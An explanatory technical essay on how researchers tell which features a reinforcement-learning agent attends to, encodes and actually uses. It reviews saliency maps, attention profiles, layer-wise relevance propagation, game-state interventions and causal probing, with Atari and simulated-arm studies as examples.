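# Causal probing of agents: telling the features an agent uses from those it only attends to

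## What it means for an agent to attend to a feature, encode it and use it

Causal probing tests whether a neural network uses a piece of information it holds. A researcher locates the information among the numbers the network computes between input and output, changes it there, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Most of this work concerns language models. An agent is a trained system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, with each action affecting what it observes next. For agents, causal probing is less common than attention analysis, which scores parts of the input by how much they mattered to a decision. Attention analysis can identify the ball on a game screen but not the distance between the ball and the paddle, and it does not show whether the feature it identifies causes the agent's action.

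### A network that plays Pong

In the video game Pong, two paddles at opposite edges of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained an agent to play Pong against the game's built-in opponent using only the screen image. At each step, the network receives an observation, which is one frame shrunk to a greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels. Four layers scan it for local patterns and pass their results to 256 memory units, which carry information from one frame to the next. A final layer produces a number for each available action and an estimate of future reward. The network converts the action numbers into probabilities. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has seen to these probabilities.

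Reward comes from points won and lost. Training ran for 40 million frames and adjusted the network's weights so that actions leading to more reward became more likely. The finished agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers the layers compute between pixels and output, change with every frame.

Nobody gave this network a definition of a ball, and its design reserves no place for the ball's height. If the network encodes the height, it does so somewhere in its activations, in whatever form training produced.

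### Three things called attention

The word "attention" has three meanings in this field. The first is saliency, which researchers compute after training as a map that scores each part of the input. The score is meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the frame, run the network again and measure how much its action outputs change. The second meaning applies to architectures with an attention module, which multiplies parts of its input by weights that a researcher can read directly. The third is human gaze, or where a player looks.

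In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared saliency with human gaze on six Atari games. They did not use attention modules, because adding one means changing the network and retraining it. Gaze shows only overt attention, and people also keep track of things they are not looking at. Saliency maps of trained agents correlated with a model of human gaze at 0.32. Maps of untrained networks correlated with it at 0.17, so part of what a map shows is what stands out in the picture. From here on, "attention" means saliency unless the sentence names attention weights or gaze.

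### Attended, encoded, used

An agent *attends* to a feature when a saliency method gives that feature a high score. It *encodes* the feature when a probe can recover it from the agent's activations. A probe is a small model, usually a weighted sum, trained to predict the feature. The agent *uses* the feature when changing only its internal value of the feature changes its behaviour in the predicted way.

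It is tempting to infer one of these from another. Pong supplies a counterexample to nearly every such inference.

An agent can attend to a feature without using it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions pass through readable quantities such as distances and end in a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the enemy paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and the paddle's height correlates with the ball's above 99%. Ordinary deep agents, trained from pixels, had sensible-looking saliency maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible while it went on playing, those agents fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was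 still on the screen.

That experiment does not prove that the agent made no use of the ball. The agent might need both objects, or it might fail because a screen without an enemy looks unlike anything in its training. To test whether it uses the ball, researchers would have to change only the agent's internal value for the ball's height.

An agent can also use a feature without attending to it. As the ball approached, the saliency map for the strong agent of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent. Another reading is possible because they blurred only the current frame. The agent's memory units still held traces of earlier frames, and the ball's path can be predicted from those. An agent could therefore depend entirely on where the ball is heading and still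 show no saliency on the ball.

Encoding without use is the easiest case to produce, especially for relations between features the agent already encodes. Suppose one weighted sum of activations gives the ball's height and another gives the paddle's. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first gives a perfect probe for the gap between the two heights, even if no later layer computes that gap. A probe for the ball's height, trained on ordinary games, could also succeed by picking up information about the enemy paddle, because the two are correlated.

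Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained probes on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. One probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting that information from the last layer's activations left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. This result applies only to the last layer, since earlier layers may already have used the information.

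*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer "true" or "false". It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Of the 100 directions that best matched the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting directions on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers. Deleting those on only the probe's list had a weaker effect but still flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random directions. The gap between shared and probe-only directions was smaller in a stricter test that ranked directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, where deleting shared directions flipped 12% of answers and deleting probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

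What an agent attends to can also differ from what it encodes. A map with the ball and the paddle both bright is equally consistent with an agent that computes the gap between them and one that reacts to each object separately. Conversely, early layers carry traces of most things on the screen, so a probe there could probably recover the displayed score even if blurring the score never changed a move.

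The only inference with some support is that an agent that uses a feature also encodes it. Elazar and colleagues argue that a model cannot use information that a probe cannot predict better than chance. This holds for an ideal probe, but any particular probe can miss information the model uses, so a failed probe is weak evidence against use. For example, a linear probe on a layer that holds the two heights separately will find the signed gap, *b* − *p*, but miss its size, |*b* − *p*|, even though the next layer can compute the size with two units and act on it.

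### Why the difference matters in practice

An agent that relies on the wrong feature can score well as long as that feature stays correlated with the right one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built a large set of altered Atari games by overwriting the games' working memory. In their LazyEnemy version of Pong, the enemy paddle freezes whenever the ball travels towards the agent. This doesn't make the game harder for a human. But agents that had learned to infer the ball's height from the enemy paddle lose that cue when they need it, and their performance drops.

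Similar failures occur in games other than Pong. Blüml and colleagues compared people and agents on 15 games, each with one alteration. People's scores rose on 13 of them, while even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents tested, lost more than half of its performance on 10. The researchers chose alterations on which most agents were already failing, so the results show that such failures are severe, but we can't infer much from them about how common the failures are. A fall in score also shows only that something in the alteration mattered, not which internal quantity went wrong.

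The fault in Pong could be fixed once it was known. Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy paddle from the objects available to their readable agents, and the resulting agents played both the ordinary game and the version with an invisible enemy.

### Observing and intervening

Freezing the paddle is an intervention, and causal theory has a notation for it. Let *B* be the ball's height and *E* the enemy paddle's height. In ordinary Pong, the program makes *E* follow *B*, so an observer who sees a high paddle can be nearly certain that the ball is high. If the observer instead sets the paddle high by editing the game's memory, the ball stays where it was. The probability of a ball height given an observed paddle height is written *P*(*B* | *E* = *e*), and the probability given that somebody set the paddle height is written *P*(*B* | do(*E* = *e*)).

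*External Validity* (2015) defines the do-operator as replacing the function that normally determines a variable with a constant, while keeping the rest of the model unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the same operation on a causal diagram as removing every arrow into the variable and keeping the arrows out of it. For a feature *Z* whose actual value is *z*, do(*Z* = *z*′) sets *Z* to a different value *z*′.

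With an agent, a researcher can intervene at three places, and the choice decides what the result can mean.

The first place to intervene is the input. Blurring a patch of pixels is easy and works on any image, but Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) object in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the altered picture no longer corresponds to any state of the game. The network may never have been given anything like it, so its response may mean little.

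Atrey and colleagues prefer to change the game itself and render the image from the changed game, so that the agent sees a valid view of an altered situation. This is a much better test of whether an object matters, but some features can't be changed separately, however the game is programmed. Moving the ball can change its height, its distance from each paddle and the angle of the coming shot all at once, and the distance between two objects can't be changed without moving at least one of them.

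Inside the network, it may be possible to change the gap without changing the two heights. The researcher shows the agent the unaltered frame, lets the computation run to some layer, and edits the activations there. This can work if the network stores the gap separately from the heights, which the researcher has to find out.

### Causal probing, step by step

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure for language models. The version below adapts it to an agent with observation *o*, action *a* and policy π.

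1. Train a probe for *Z*. Record the activations **h** at one layer over many frames, together with the true value of *Z* in each frame, and fit the probe to predict one from the other.
2. Edit the activations. On a new frame, use the probe to turn **h** into an altered version **ĥ** that encodes *z*′ in place of *z*.
3. Finish the forward pass. Feed **ĥ** into the next layer and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
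4. Compare the actions. Set π(*a* | *o*) beside π(*a* | *o*, do(*Z* = *z*′)).

In Canby and colleagues' example, *Z* is the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. When the subject is "boy", the model predicts the verb "opens"; after *Z* is edited from singular to plural, it should predict "open". In Pong, *Z* could be the height of the ball above the agent's own paddle. On a frame where the ball is higher and the agent favours moving up, the researcher sets *Z* to a negative value. An agent that uses *Z* to steer should now favour moving down, even though the ball on the screen has not moved.

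The prediction has to specify how the action will change, because almost any large enough disturbance of the activations will change it somehow. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) includes a test of this kind on reinforcement-learning agents that must steer a simple machine whose state they cannot see. Allchin shifts the activations along the direction that encodes the state, checks whether the preferred action changes as predicted from the machine's rules, and compares the effect with that of an equally large shift in a random direction.

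The do-operator by definition changes one variable and nothing else, but a real edit may leave part of the old value in place or disturb neighbouring quantities. Canby and colleagues found a tradeoff between these two faults in every method they tried. If the Pong agent keeps moving up after the edit, it may be ignoring the gap, or it may be using a trace of the gap's old value that the edit missed.

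Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that the researcher has to choose *Z* in advance and may never think of the quantity that matters most in the network.

### Where the proposal comes from

An attention map could help with that choice by narrowing down which objects a candidate variable should involve. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) suggest combining the two methods. They add up saliency over each labelled object, average it over many observations, and track the resulting attention profile through training. They state that profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses the features it attends to, so they pair the profiles with tests of behaviour.

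Beylier and colleagues also acknowledge in their discussion that the method needs labels for objects, and that labelling by object may hide relations such as distances and velocities. They name three possible ways to go beyond object-level attribution: automatic segmentation tools, relational abstractions and causal probing. Segmentation would save the labour of labelling, and relational abstractions would supply quantities such as the gap between ball and paddle, but only causal probing addresses whether the agent uses those quantities. They carried out none of the three and describe no experiment that would, so a study that starts from an attention profile and ends with an edit inside the same agent has to combine work that other groups did separately.

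## Measuring what an agent attends to, object by object

The attention profile of Beylier and colleagues reduces saliency maps to one number per object, so researchers can plot attention to each object during training.

Earlier studies had followed attention through training. Greydanus and colleagues compared saliency maps from copies of their agents saved ten million frames apart, but judged them by eye. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) measured the changes in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. They trained six networks, saved each one 200 times and measured saliency on the same recorded frames every time. Attention to the ball rose first, before the networks could play properly, and attention to the paddle followed. After roughly 40 of the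 200 training periods, attention grew on the tunnels cleared at the edges of the wall. A ball sent through a tunnel bounces around above the bricks and scores quickly. A smaller network attended to the ball and paddle early but never to the tunnels, and Lapuschkin and colleagues report that it returned only three balls in four.

Guo and colleagues tracked agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that their scores rose as their saliency maps came to resemble human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.81. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the resemblance was higher than usual just before an agent lost a life. In one such frame, the agent attended to the ghost, as a person would, but still ran into it.

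### From labelled objects to a profile

Beylier and colleagues turned this kind of tracking into a general procedure:

1. Choose the objects and label them. In Pong these are the ball, the two paddles and the two displayed scores. The game's memory supplies the coordinates of whatever moves.
2. Fix a set of 50 observations, each a stack of four successive frames. Every object must be present, and none may overlap. The observations come from both trained and untrained agents.
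3. Compute relevance at the last hidden layer, which in the Atari networks has 512 units and sits directly before the outputs. Relevance is a unit's share of the output.
4. Keep the smallest group of units that together carry at least 90% of the relevance.
5. Trace each of these units back to the input separately, which gives one map per unit.
6. Add up each map over the pixels of each object, weight the sums by the units' relevance, and average over the observations.

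In symbols, the profile value of object *o* is

*h*(*o*) = (1/*N*) Σₓ Σₖ *r*ₖ(*x*) · *R*ₖ(*o*, *x*)

Here *N* is the number of observations, *x* runs over them, and *k* runs over the units kept in step 4. *r*ₖ(*x*) is unit *k*'s relevance to the output, and *R*ₖ(*o*, *x*) is the fraction of unit *k*'s map that falls on object *o*. Suppose two units have relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and half of the first unit's map and a tenth of the second's falls on the ball. The ball's value for that observation is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

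Because the observations stay the same, any change in the profile during training must come from changes in the network's weights. However, the sample is somewhat artificial, since the rule against overlaps can exclude the moments when objects meet.

The sum over pixels also favours large objects, so a wall of bricks can score higher than a ball just because it is larger. Lapuschkin and colleagues had divided by area. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), which used a forerunner of the procedure, also adjusted for size by averaging over an object's highlighted pixels. When Beylier and colleagues later doubled the size of the ball in Pong, its share of attention rose even in untrained networks. Comparing two agents' attention to the same object is therefore safer than comparing one agent's attention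 to two objects.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Steps 3 and 5 need a way to trace an output back through the network. Beylier and colleagues mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The method divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues down to the pixels. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. If *q*ᵢⱼ measures how much unit *i* contributed to unit *j* in the layer above, then unit *i* receives

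*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*q*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *q*ᵢⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

Different rules define the contribution differently. The αβ-rule multiplies each unit's activation by its weight and treats positive and negative products separately:

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (α · *z*ᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ⁺ − β · *z*ᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ⁻) · *R*ⱼ, where α − β = 1

Suppose a unit with relevance 1 has three inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, they receive 1.5, 0.5 and −1, which also add up to 1. Beylier and colleagues used the first setting for the games, where pixel values and activations are never negative, and the second for a simulated arm, where they can be negative.

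At the pixels the αβ-rule runs into trouble, because a black pixel has the value zero and would receive no relevance, and most of an Atari screen is black. For the first layer they therefore used the ω²-rule, which comes from the theory that Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, developed. It ignores the pixel's value and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

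*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*w*ᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ²) · *R*ⱼ

A map can keep the total constant and still be wrong. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the output evenly over the whole picture, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would also preserve the total. Whether the map is correct depends on the propagation rules. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a serious fault in the rules used here.

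With α = 1 and β = 0, propagating relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends towards a matrix that sends every vector in the same direction, so almost any relevance assigned at the output produces the same map at the input. In an image classifier, the map for "Persian cat" nearly coincided with the map for "King Charles spaniel". Even in a six-layer network, random relevance vectors at the final layer produced nearly identical results lower down, with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999. The maps also converged with α = 2 and β = 1. A later theoretical paper, *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), offers an explanation of how such maps can look sensible and pass tests that cover parts of the image, yet hardly change when researchers randomise the network's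 parameters.

Sixt and colleagues tested image classifiers rather than game-playing agents, but the attention profile uses the same settings. If the maps of different hidden units are nearly the same, weighting them by relevance changes little, and the profile mostly describes the layers near the input. Fixing the observations doesn't rule this out, because training changes those layers too. Beylier and colleagues guarded against it better by repeating their main measurements with gradient and perturbation methods, which don't have this fault.

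### Gradients and perturbations

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the input. Perturbation saliency instead makes a visible change to the frame, such as the blur that Greydanus and colleagues use. Their score for a location is ½‖π(*I*) − π(*I*′)‖², where *I*′ is the frame blurred at that location and π is the vector of action logits, not probabilities. Gradients take little compute, but the change they describe may lead away from realistic frames. Blurring keeps the change local and easy to interpret, but it requires a separate run of the network for every patch.

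Gradient and perturbation maps can disagree with relevance propagation about the same agent. In Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that gradient maps peaked beside the ball, where moving the ball would have changed the output most, and gave no weight to the tunnel. In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation each put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the labelled objects. They took this as a reason to prefer relevance propagation. Its maps are sharper and easier to read, but they can still be wrong.

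Greydanus and colleagues ran one test where they knew what the networks should rely on. They added pixels to each frame that showed an expert agent's preferred move, and trained networks to copy the expert. Control networks received random values in the same pixels. Both kinds of network played well and looked alike while playing, but perturbation saliency highlighted the hint pixels only in the networks that had received real hints.

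### Breakout and the recoloured bricks

Beylier and colleagues first compared four training algorithms on four Atari games. DQN and QR-DQN estimate the future reward of each action and learn from a replay buffer, a store of past moves that they reuse many times. A2C and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly and learn from recent play. All the agents had the same architecture up to the output layer.

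In Breakout, every algorithm first shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before its performance improved much. DQN and QR-DQN then returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, while the bricks' share stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. The game scores alone would not have been enough to detect this split, since QR-DQN scored about 400, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200. Attention profiles also differed by algorithm in the other three games. On a scale from 0 (no separation between algorithms) to 1 (complete separation), the results ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

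They then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward at points during training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. All three alternative saliency methods also showed DQN and QR-DQN attending heavily to the bricks.

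This is good evidence that the profile identified a real weakness, and the control rules out the possibility that any change of that size would have done the same damage. But recolouring changes the bricks' appearance, not their positions. It does not set the agent's internal value of any variable, such as the number of bricks left in a column. An agent that plans its shots around gaps in the wall could fail because it no longer recognises the wall. An agent that doesn't use the gaps could also fail, if the unfamiliar brightness disturbs the layers that locate the ball. The good performance of A2C and PPO doesn't show that they ignore the bricks, because they may use the bricks' positions and be unaffected by their colour.

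The size of the replay buffer may be one source of the difference. When Beylier and colleagues varied it between 100 and a million stored moves, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This strengthens the evidence for a link between attention and fragility, since both changed within a single algorithm, but buffer size also affects much else about what an agent learns.

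### Two balls in Pong

The second study changed the reward and kept the picture the same. Beylier and colleagues built a Pong game with two balls. In the distractor version, only the first ball affected the score. In the dual version, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. They trained 50 A2C agents on each version.

Agents from the distractor version attended mainly to the first ball, and agents from the dual version mainly to the second. The profiles separated almost completely by version (0.97 on the same scale). But the distractor agents never stopped attending to the second ball, even though it gave them no reward.

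To see whether this mattered in play, the researchers gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents usually went for the ball that had received more attention. The distractor agents still sometimes played the worthless ball, so their leftover attention to it was related to their behaviour.

It is less clear what that something is. Training shaped both the attention and the choices, so the two could match even if neither ball's attended position drove the paddle. The distractor agents might have learned to pursue the second ball, or they might sometimes have mistaken it for the first. Such mistakes are more plausible than they might seem, because the network receives greyscale images. One ball is off-white and the other yellow, and the standard conversion formula gives them brightnesses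 of about 236 and 226 out of 255. Beylier and colleagues retrained agents with the colours swapped and found the same attention pattern, but the two greys are so similar that the swap changed the images very little.

The agents must have had some way to tell the balls apart, since the two versions produced opposite preferences. They may have used the opponent's paddle, which the program always places at the height of the first ball. If so, part of what they knew about the first ball would appear in the profile as attention to the opponent. Choosing between these explanations would require editing the agent's internal value for one ball's position.

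### Buttons that move

In the third study, agents control a simulated arm with 26 muscles, using images and proprioception, the body's information about its own joints and muscles. In one task, a screen shows a colour and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button. The agents attended more to proprioception than to vision, and Beylier and colleagues suspected that they had memorised where the buttons were. If the buttons are always in the same places, an agent that has memorised them needs to see only the screen.

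They therefore trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, these agents paid more attention to the buttons than ten agents trained with fixed buttons (*p* = 0.009, a large effect of 1.31 standard deviations). Gradient saliency also gave the moving-button group a higher average, but the difference was not statistically conclusive. Gradient saliency was the only other method they tried on the arm, because training takes days.

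The result fits the suspicion, but the two groups also differed in how well they had learned the task. Agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average and agents with moving buttons scored −4.5, so the agents that attended more to the buttons had barely learned to press the right ones. A more direct test of memorisation would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones and check whether the arm still reached for the old positions.

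### What the labels leave out

Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of labels can bias the analysis. In another task, where the arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car, they labelled the same images at four levels of detail, from whole objects down to individual shapes, and added errors to the labels. Leaving out an object affected the coarse labels most, while misnaming objects affected the finest labels most. The profile also omits anything without a label, even if the agent depends on it heavily.

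Relations such as distances have no label either, but the 2024 version of the method partly addressed this by counting hidden units whose maps covered several objects at once. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf found units that combined the ball with the agent's paddle and others that combined it with the opponent's. A unit that computes the distance between ball and paddle would show up this way, but so would one that adds their heights or one that becomes active whenever either object is near the top of the screen.

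Attention to velocity can be measured separately only when velocity is a separate input. The simulated arm receives the speed of each joint as its own number, so Beylier and colleagues could see attention to joint velocities grow during training while attention to accelerations fell. In Pong, the ball's velocity appears only as a change in its position between frames, so any relevance it has counts as attention to the ball. When they made the ball faster without changing its appearance, attention to the agent's own paddle rose until it exceeded attention to the opponent's. They suggest that the faster ball left less room for error. If so, the agents were responding to a relation between the ball's speed and the paddle's position, which appeared in the profile as more attention to the paddle.

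## Checking an attention map by changing the game

Making a perturbation saliency map is an experiment, because the researcher blurs part of a frame, runs the network again and measures the effect on the output. A gradient gives the effect of a very small change of the same sort, while relevance propagation changes nothing. Critics often call saliency maps correlational, but with perturbation maps the correlational step comes afterwards, when somebody notices that the ball is bright on the map and the paddle is in the right place, and concludes that the agent is tracking the ball.

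The experiment's weakness, as Atrey and colleagues point out, is that it changes the pixels and not the game. If the network responds strongly to a Pong screen with a smudge in place of the ball, it may be responding to the missing ball or to the smudge, and the map looks the same either way.

### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions on images by what they change:

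| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changes | stays | stays | adding noise designed to fool the network |
| Semantics-preserving | changes | changes | stays | mirroring the screen |
| Fat-hand | changes | changes | changes | moving the player's character somewhere else |

Most saliency perturbations are distortions. In the other two classes of perturbation, the researcher alters the game, which then renders the new image. The term "fat-hand" comes from causal modelling, where it describes an intervention that is meant to change one thing but also changes others.

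An intervention's class also depends on the concept being studied. Shifting the whole wall of bricks in Breakout to the left preserves the concept of a tunnel, because a tunnel through the wall keeps its shape. But the shift also changes the distance from the ball to the tunnel, so it is fat-handed for a researcher studying that distance.

### From a bright region to a testable claim

To see how researchers were using saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took a salient region to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

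Two of those three came from Annasamy and Sycara, who edited the game image. They put an extra pellet beside a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual path, and the agent passed it by. They also inverted a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. The third concerned Seaquest, a submarine game. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they watched it play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The survey covers a small, early literature, so the count is better evidence of what researchers did then than of what they do now.

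Some of the claims could not have been tested at all. According to one, a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. Nobody had said how misunderstanding a diver would differ from shooting at whatever is nearby, so no observation could count against the claim. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form instead:

{concepts *X*} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation *R*}, resulting in {behaviour *B*}

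*X* comes from the map and *B* from the agent's play, but *R* is a guess about the inside of the network. The test is to change the game in a way that *R* should still apply, then compute the saliency again. Because the trained weights are fixed, an agent with a general representation of tunnels should produce similar saliency on a tunnel somewhere else.

The researchers ran their experiments in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that let them set any part of the game state. They trained agents with A2C on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game resembling Pac-Man. They then computed gradient maps, blur maps and object saliency maps, which show how much the network's output changes when a whole object is masked. They measured a concept's saliency as the average saliency inside a box drawn around it.

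### The tunnel in Breakout

The first claim was that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim the ball at it. Atrey and colleagues took a frame in which the tunnel was bright on the attention map and changed it in three ways: mirroring the bricks alone, mirroring the bricks with the ball and paddle, and shifting the bricks sideways by different amounts.

The brightness on the saliency map did not move with the tunnel. It faded when the researchers shifted the wall left and increased when they shifted it right. The paddle was on the right in the original frame, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. They concluded that the popular explanation about aiming does not hold for all possible tunnels, and that location was at least partly responsible for the saliency.

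This is good evidence that the bright patch is not a general tunnel detector. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent aims at tunnels, because the comparison used only saliency maps and nobody measured where the agent sent the ball. The agent could have learned to aim at tunnels only on the side where they usually appeared in its own games, which would be a narrow but real skill. To find out, a researcher would have to let the agent play on from the altered frames and count the shots that went through the tunnel.

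### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, even though the score doesn't show where the enemies are. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or that it might use the score to look up its next move, since the game is deterministic and the same score tends to come up at the same point on a familiar route.

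They changed the score in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- holding it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

The results are averages over 50 samples and cover the first 1,000 steps. The agents earned less reward, typically because they died early, and the size of the loss depended on how the score was changed. However, object saliency on the score followed very nearly the same course as in an unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was 0.274 for resets, 0.142 for random scores, 0.119 for falling scores and 0.041 for fixed ones.

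Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but their table shows three of the four as significant. The discrepancy matters little because even the largest correlation accounts for under 8% of the variation (0.274² ≈ 0.075). The *p*-values are also consistent with a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, although each step of a game closely resembles the one before. When an agent died, the researchers set its saliency to zero and froze its reward, which could produce some correlation by itself. Blur maps gave correlations between −0.10 and −0.02. Gradient maps gave correlations of 0.26 to 0.29 for the random, fixed and falling scores.

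Of the three experiments, this one is the most informative, because it measured play as well as saliency. The score was salient, and the agent's play did depend on it. But the saliency looked much the same whether the score was helping the agent play normally or causing it to die early. A researcher with only the maps could not have told these cases apart, or worked out how the score affected the moves. The results fit the lookup explanation, but they also fit the possibility that unexpected digits disturbed the layers that locate the enemies, in which case the agent might not be using the value of the score.

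### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones, which suggested the agent had learned to identify close enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues compared each enemy's object saliency with its distance from the player. The relationship was weak and inconsistent. One enemy became slightly brighter as it came closer (a correlation of −0.275 with distance), while another became slightly dimmer (0.119).

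They then moved salient enemies closer to the player and farther away. If closeness caused the saliency, brightness should have fallen steadily with distance. The slopes for the five enemies ranged from −0.033 to 0.013, and none was distinguishable from zero (the smallest *p*-value was 0.47).

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for the blur maps, but their table shows that in ordinary play all five enemies were brighter when close, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one clearly showed the same trend (−0.126, *p* = 0.01), and one such result in five tests is weak evidence. So the visual impression had some basis for blur maps, but something that usually accompanies closeness may have caused the brightness. The samples of moved enemies were also smaller, so the tests could have missed a weak effect.

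The agent may still use distance. Nobody recorded whether it turned away when an enemy appeared beside it. A distant enemy can matter as much to the agent's choice of route as a close one matters to its escape, and saliency would then be the same at every distance even though the agent always used distance.

### Randomising the network

Another kind of check keeps the picture and changes the network. If a method produces the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map can't be showing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to image classifiers in two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, working down from the output layer and drawing a new map at each stage. The second compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled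 labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken these for maps of a trained network. Sixt and colleagues found that relevance propagation also failed the weight test, as one would expect if the later layers barely affect the map.

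Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the outcome. Adebayo and colleagues used handwritten digits among other images, and a digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network's map may well highlight the digit, and so should a correct map of the trained network. The two maps then match even if the method is sound. In causal terms, the task is a common cause: it determines both what the trained network learned and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over the tasks that an image *x* could belong to:

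Λ(*x*) = Σₜ (*S*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)) · *P*(*T* = *t* | *X* = *x*)

Here *S* is the map, *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and *M*′ is a random network. If Λ(*x*) is zero, the method is not responding to the network.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a correct map has to differ from a random network's map. In one, each picture showed a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, as plain gradients did, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. This shows that the method can respond to what a network has learned. It doesn't validate the method's maps of ordinary images, which still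 look alike for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but suspect that it is too weak to rank methods.

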